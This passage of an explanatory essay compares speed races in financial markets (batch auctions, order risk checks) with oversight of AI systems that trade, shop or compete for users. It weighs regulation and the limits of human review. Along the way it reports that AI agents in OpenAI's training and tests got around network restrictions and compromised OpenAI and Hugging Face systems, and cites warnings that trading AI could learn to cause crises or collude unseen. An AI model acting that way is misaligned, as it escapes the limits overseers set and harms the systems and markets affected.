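| What the exchanges choose | Profit of batch exchanges | Profit of continuous exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All trade continuously | – | Less than 30% in total |
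| One holds batch auctions | More than 83% | Nothing |
| Two or more hold batch auctions | Nothing | Nothing |

If only one exchange runs batch auctions, it wins all the trading, because its market makers don't have to charge for the risk of sniping. It can therefore set a substantial fee and still be cheaper for investors. But once a second exchange copies it, the two cut their fees to zero, and neither can sell speed anymore. Each exchange would gain by being the only one to switch, but they all do better if nobody switches. Exchanges that expect rivals to copy them quickly have good reason not to switch.

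This is the trading firms' dilemma in reverse, because exchanges that avoid batch auctions are already protecting their joint profits, at investors' expense.

A regulator could require every exchange to hold batch auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim think a smaller intervention might be enough, such as a period in which nobody may copy the first exchange to switch. In the example above, suppose the three groups share their speed profits equally. The first to switch would lose at most 10% of the value of sniping each year, forever, but would gain at least 83% of it each year until its rivals copied it. If it discounts future income by 10% a year, about 16 months of protection would make switching worthwhile, ignoring the cost of setting up the auctions.

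The model fits several facts about American exchanges: trading fees are tiny, exchanges' income from selling speed has grown, and no large exchange has replaced continuous trading with batches. Its prediction that a lone batch exchange would take over the market is untested, and depends on investors moving to another exchange for even the smallest saving. IEX also protects market makers from sniping, yet it has only about 4% of American share trading after a decade as an exchange. This doesn't refute the model, because IEX doesn't use batches, but it suggests that traders move more slowly than the model assumes.

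This explanation works less well for Taiwan's exchange, which faced little competition and could have kept batch auctions without losing many customers. Indriawan and colleagues suggest a simpler motive, which is that exchanges earn fees on volume and continuous trading increases it. That could explain Taiwan's decision but is less convincing in the United States, where fees are so low.

### Would firms use the time to check their orders?

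A batch auction gives a firm more time for checks than most speed bumps do. In the earlier model, auctions every 100 milliseconds cut the gain from dropping a one-millisecond check to 0.8 pence a race, far below the 30 pence that the firm risked. That gain grows in proportion to the length of the check, so any check shorter than 37.5 milliseconds would be worth keeping. This limit is 300 times the 125 microseconds that American brokers' filters took in 2009, but it is still far too short for a person, since a 30-second human review would need at least 80 seconds between auctions.

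The firm could also send its order immediately, check it during the rest of the interval and cancel it if something is wrong. This works in a batch auction because the cancellation only has to arrive before the deadline, but it doesn't work with IEX's coil.

Budish and his coauthors have made related arguments, mainly about computing. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote that batching "respects the limits of computers" and would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer. Budish's slides in the New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* add that batching would simplify the work of exchanges, regulators and trading programs, and that even 10 milliseconds is a long time for a computer. A simpler task leaves more room for checks, but a firm could use that room to run a more complex trading strategy.

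None of the studies described here measured whether batch auctions led firms to check their orders more carefully. The laboratory traders had no checks to keep or drop, and the research on Taiwan and Europe covers prices and trading. Useful evidence would include how long each firm's checks take, how many orders they cover and how many mistaken orders reach the exchange.

Taiwan's brokers may still have such records from before and after March 2020. If they shortened their checks after the switch, mainly for heavily traded shares, and Korean brokers did not, competition for speed would be a likely cause. An exchange could run a more reliable test by introducing batch auctions for randomly chosen shares and comparing how firms check orders for those shares and for the rest.

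## Would the same remedies work for AI systems?

The remedies from financial markets would work best for AI that trades, because its orders already pass through brokers and exchanges that can check or delay them. Banks and payment networks could do some of this for AI agents that shop. Companies that compete for users of chatbots and coding agents have no comparable intermediary. In all three settings, extra time makes an action safer only if a person or a program uses that time to catch mistakes.

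### What an exchange has that other systems lack

A stock exchange can change how a race works because every order sent to it passes through its matching engine. It has one clock that shows which message came first and one rulebook its members have agreed to follow. It also receives separate orders, which it can count, limit and sometimes cancel.

A rule that ignores small leads needs a shared clock, and a check that nobody can skip has to sit at a point that every action passes through. Liability needs neither, but a court or regulator has to be able to trace the harm to somebody who can pay for it. A company can introduce a check that uses fewer resources on its own, without any of these things, as Anthropic did with its safety classifiers.

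An exchange controls only the trading it hosts. When Eurex began delaying snipers in options, some snipers apparently moved to Euronext. The American rule on risk checks was harder to escape because it covered every broker with direct access to an exchange. A remedy for AI is also likely to fail if rivals can easily take their business somewhere the remedy doesn't apply.

| Remedy | AI that trades | AI agents that shop | AI companies competing for users |
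|---|---|---|---|
| A check that everyone must run | Already law in the US, the EU and Britain | Banks and payment networks could run it | Governments could require it, but users could switch to a foreign or downloadable model |
| A cheaper check | Works for limits on price and size, less well for judging a strategy | Works for spending limits | Has worked for some safety filters |
| Liability or a deposit | Covers a firm's own losses better than a market-wide crash | A prepaid balance caps the user's loss | Hard to apply when nobody can trace the harm |
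| A rule that ignores small leads | An exchange could adopt it | A shop could adopt it for scarce goods | Would change little, since a slightly later answer is still useful |

### AI that trades

The compulsory risk checks already cover AI, because they apply to every order, whether a simple formula or a language model produced it.

Trading firms have been cautious with the newest systems. They already use older AI techniques to improve their predictions, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that over half the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. But the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading. Firms held back partly because they thought the risks of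 such unpredictable systems outweighed the gains. A firm bears much of the cost of its own bad trades, so it has reason to be careful even when its rivals are not.

The committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, is more concerned about costs that firms don't bear. If many AI systems rely on the same model or data, they may buy the same assets and then all sell at once in a crisis. The Bank also warned in 2025 that a system could learn that crises are profitable and try to cause one, or learn to collude with other systems without its owner's knowledge. In the earlier model, the firm's own share of these losses, s, is small.

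Checking orders one at a time would not prevent such a crash, just as it would probably not have prevented the flash crash of 2010. The IMF suggested in October 2024 that authorities and exchanges consider new circuit breakers for crashes that start with AI. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need similar safeguards to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI causes a collapse.

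The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record a discussion among companies and academics, include the concern that AI agents could make decisions too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers to work. Some members also feared that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI poses dangers that ordinary algorithmic trading doesn't.

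Batch auctions could give AI traders time for slower checks. With the figures from the earlier model, a firm keeps any check that takes less than 37.5% of the interval between auctions. OpenAI's ready-made check takes a median of 1.5 seconds with its default model, so a firm would keep it only if the interval were longer than four seconds. OpenAI designed that check for conversations, but a language model that reviewed trades might take about as long. Taiwan's old five-second auctions would have left enough time, but the 0.1-second interval that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest would be too short. Firms that disliked such long intervals could move to a continuous market, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, unless regulators made those markets change too.

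### AI agents that shop

AI agents now mostly recommend purchases and people complete them, according to Breeden, but technology companies and payment systems are working to automate that last step. The payer's bank, the card network and the shop can each refuse a payment, though each has only part of the information about the purchase.

A network that checked every agent's payment would delay all agents equally, so no agent could get ahead by skipping the check. But AI companies and shops could move to a network with fewer checks. Breeden warns that companies are developing separate rules for how agents pay, which could produce "walled gardens" that don't work with one another. This would make a common check harder to introduce. A single dominant network could introduce one easily but also use its position to exclude competitors.

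A spending limit takes little effort to apply and works at any speed. If a user gives an agent a prepaid account with £200 in it, the agent can't lose more than £200 of the user's money. The limit does less to protect everyone else. Ten thousand agents with the same fault could still send £2 million to a fraudulent shop. The Bank's committee warned that companies might adopt payment agents without taking enough account of the extra fraud. Breeden lists liability for mistaken and fraudulent purchases among the main questions regulators still have to settle, along with how users can safely authorize many purchases at once.

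Agents don't usually have to race each other to make payments, but they sometimes do when buying things. If a shop sells 1,000 concert tickets in order of arrival, they may sell out while an agent waits for its user's approval. The shop could instead collect requests for five minutes and then choose among them at random. With the same figures as before, an agent would then benefit from keeping any check that took less than about 112 seconds, which is long enough for many users to read and approve a purchase. The shop would also have to limit each customer to one request, or some agents would send thousands.

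### AI companies competing for users

No single company or network stands between all AI services and their users. Someone who dislikes a slow or strict chatbot can switch to another, or download a model and run it without a filter. Anthropic's experience suggests that less burdensome checks can survive in this market, but a company has to want them.

The closest equivalent to a batch auction would be a rule that developers hold new models until shared release dates. A developer that spent an extra week on tests would then often release on the same day as its rivals. But this would need an authority that every serious competitor obeyed.

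The organizations that use AI have little power over its developers. Hospitals and banks often notice a problem first, but as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, they can suspend only their own use of the system. They must also notify its provider and the authorities. Liability could reach further, because it doesn't depend on a gatekeeper. A court would still have to connect a particular harm to a particular system, and the developer would need enough money to pay.

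Financial regulators may gain some indirect control. Britain can designate a company a "critical third party" if the failure of its services could threaten the financial system, and regulators then oversee those services. Breeden (2026) confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that this could apply to AI providers, although the Treasury had not designated any company by April 2026.

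Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could jointly refuse to deal with developers that reject outside supervision. Binding limits on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed up, so no developer would have to slow down alone. This would help developers that want to be careful but fear losing the race. The limits would not bind developers that refused to sign, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

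### What do the current rules require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust automatic output too much, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. The article sets no minimum time for review, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

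These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the starting date for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the original proposal, lists human oversight among the duties to be postponed. For AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028.

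Even then, Article 14 will cover little of the competition described here. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that Annex III includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. The annex doesn't list share trading, shopping agents or general-purpose chatbots either. RTS 6 already requires European trading firms to monitor their algorithms, but it also doesn't require a person to approve each trade.

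International financial regulators have mostly issued warnings and advice. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them, warned in November 2024 that AI could make markets more likely to move together and leave banks dependent on a few suppliers. In June 2026 it proposed 12 practices for financial companies, including human oversight. Its *Presentation on the FSB Sound Practices for AI Consultation Report* describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in October 2026.

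Regulators no longer expect people to check everything. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the June advice. Breeden similarly thinks that keeping a person involved in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

### Would people use the extra time well?

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. The timing condition can be written as

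t_notice + t_decide + t_stop < t_harm

The terms on the left are how long people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the system stop. The term on the right, t_harm, is the time before the harm becomes irreversible. Slowing a system down increases t_harm, but it doesn't make anyone better at noticing or deciding.

In fast markets, people can take too long just to notice a problem. In a 2013 article in *Scientific Reports*, Neil Johnson and colleagues identified 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. A chess grandmaster, they wrote, needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that she is in trouble.

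They also argued that markets behave differently at these speeds because only machines can interact. The evidence for this is weaker, since prices don't show who was trading. Golub, Keane and Poon examined similar crashes in 2012 and attributed most of them to a type of order that can trade at several prices on one exchange at once. No person could have intervened in time, whatever the cause.

Even two months may not be enough if people don't understand what they have noticed. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but recognized its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite.

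People also tend to accept what a machine proposes, even when they have more than the milliseconds traders have to react. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms one at a time, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

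A 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, Article 14's requirement that people be able to remain aware of the bias will do little to reduce it.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of governments' algorithms. Green found that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift blame from the officials who adopted it to the employee who uses it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its method of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

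Green's argument is strongest against rules that require people to approve many decisions one by one. People may do better when they review fewer, more important decisions, as Claude Code's users seemed to do when they reviewed its plans.

### Setting limits in advance

People can control a machine that acts faster than they can react by setting limits beforehand, letting software enforce them and reviewing the results afterwards. Price bands on American exchanges already work this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automatic limits can interrupt an activity before anyone fully understands its cause. In the inequality, t_decide falls almost to zero because people made the decision earlier.

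Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. They would treat the decision to let a system run as irreversible if it acts too quickly for people to respond, and would require two people to approve that decision in advance.

Limits protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and they can be far too loose, as Citigroup's $2 billion limit for each stock was. Later review can reveal what the limits missed, but rare problems take longer to find. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 42 people working eight-hour days, while one person could review a random 1% in less than half a day. If ten of each day's actions are harmful, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one each day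 and a 95% chance over 30 days. A reviewer who recognizes harmful actions could therefore catch a recurring fault within weeks, but would probably miss a single disastrous action.

Reviewers also need a record of earlier corrections. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that organizations document each intervention and its effects, so they can later judge whether the intervention was appropriate and adjust the system.

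Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. These figures would help show whether a developer was starting its next model before resolving serious questions about the last, which the researchers call "review debt". They don't argue that checking has to be faster than building. Because a developer could manipulate both figures, they want an outside supervisor to keep the records.

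Publishing the figures would not slow a developer down, so one company could start without falling far behind its rivals. For the same reason, publication might change very little unless customers or regulators acted on the figures. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

### What waiting costs

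Some delays would help attackers, which is why Breeden wants financial companies to install security patches quickly. A rule that made every defender wait for human approval would give attackers more time, and the attackers would not follow it. An exchange avoids this problem because it can delay both sides.

Delays also make services worse. If an AI service gives a billion answers a day, a check that adds 1.5 seconds to each makes its users wait a total of about 417,000 hours a day. Human review could take much longer. *The Law of Stop* describes California's PAUSE Act, a failed bill that would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying until someone working for its operator had reviewed the exchange. This could prevent a harmful reply, but it could also leave a user in distress without any reply.

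A company can reduce these drawbacks by delaying only the actions that are hardest to undo. A shopping agent could compare prices and fill a basket without interruption, then wait for approval before sending money that its user can't get back.
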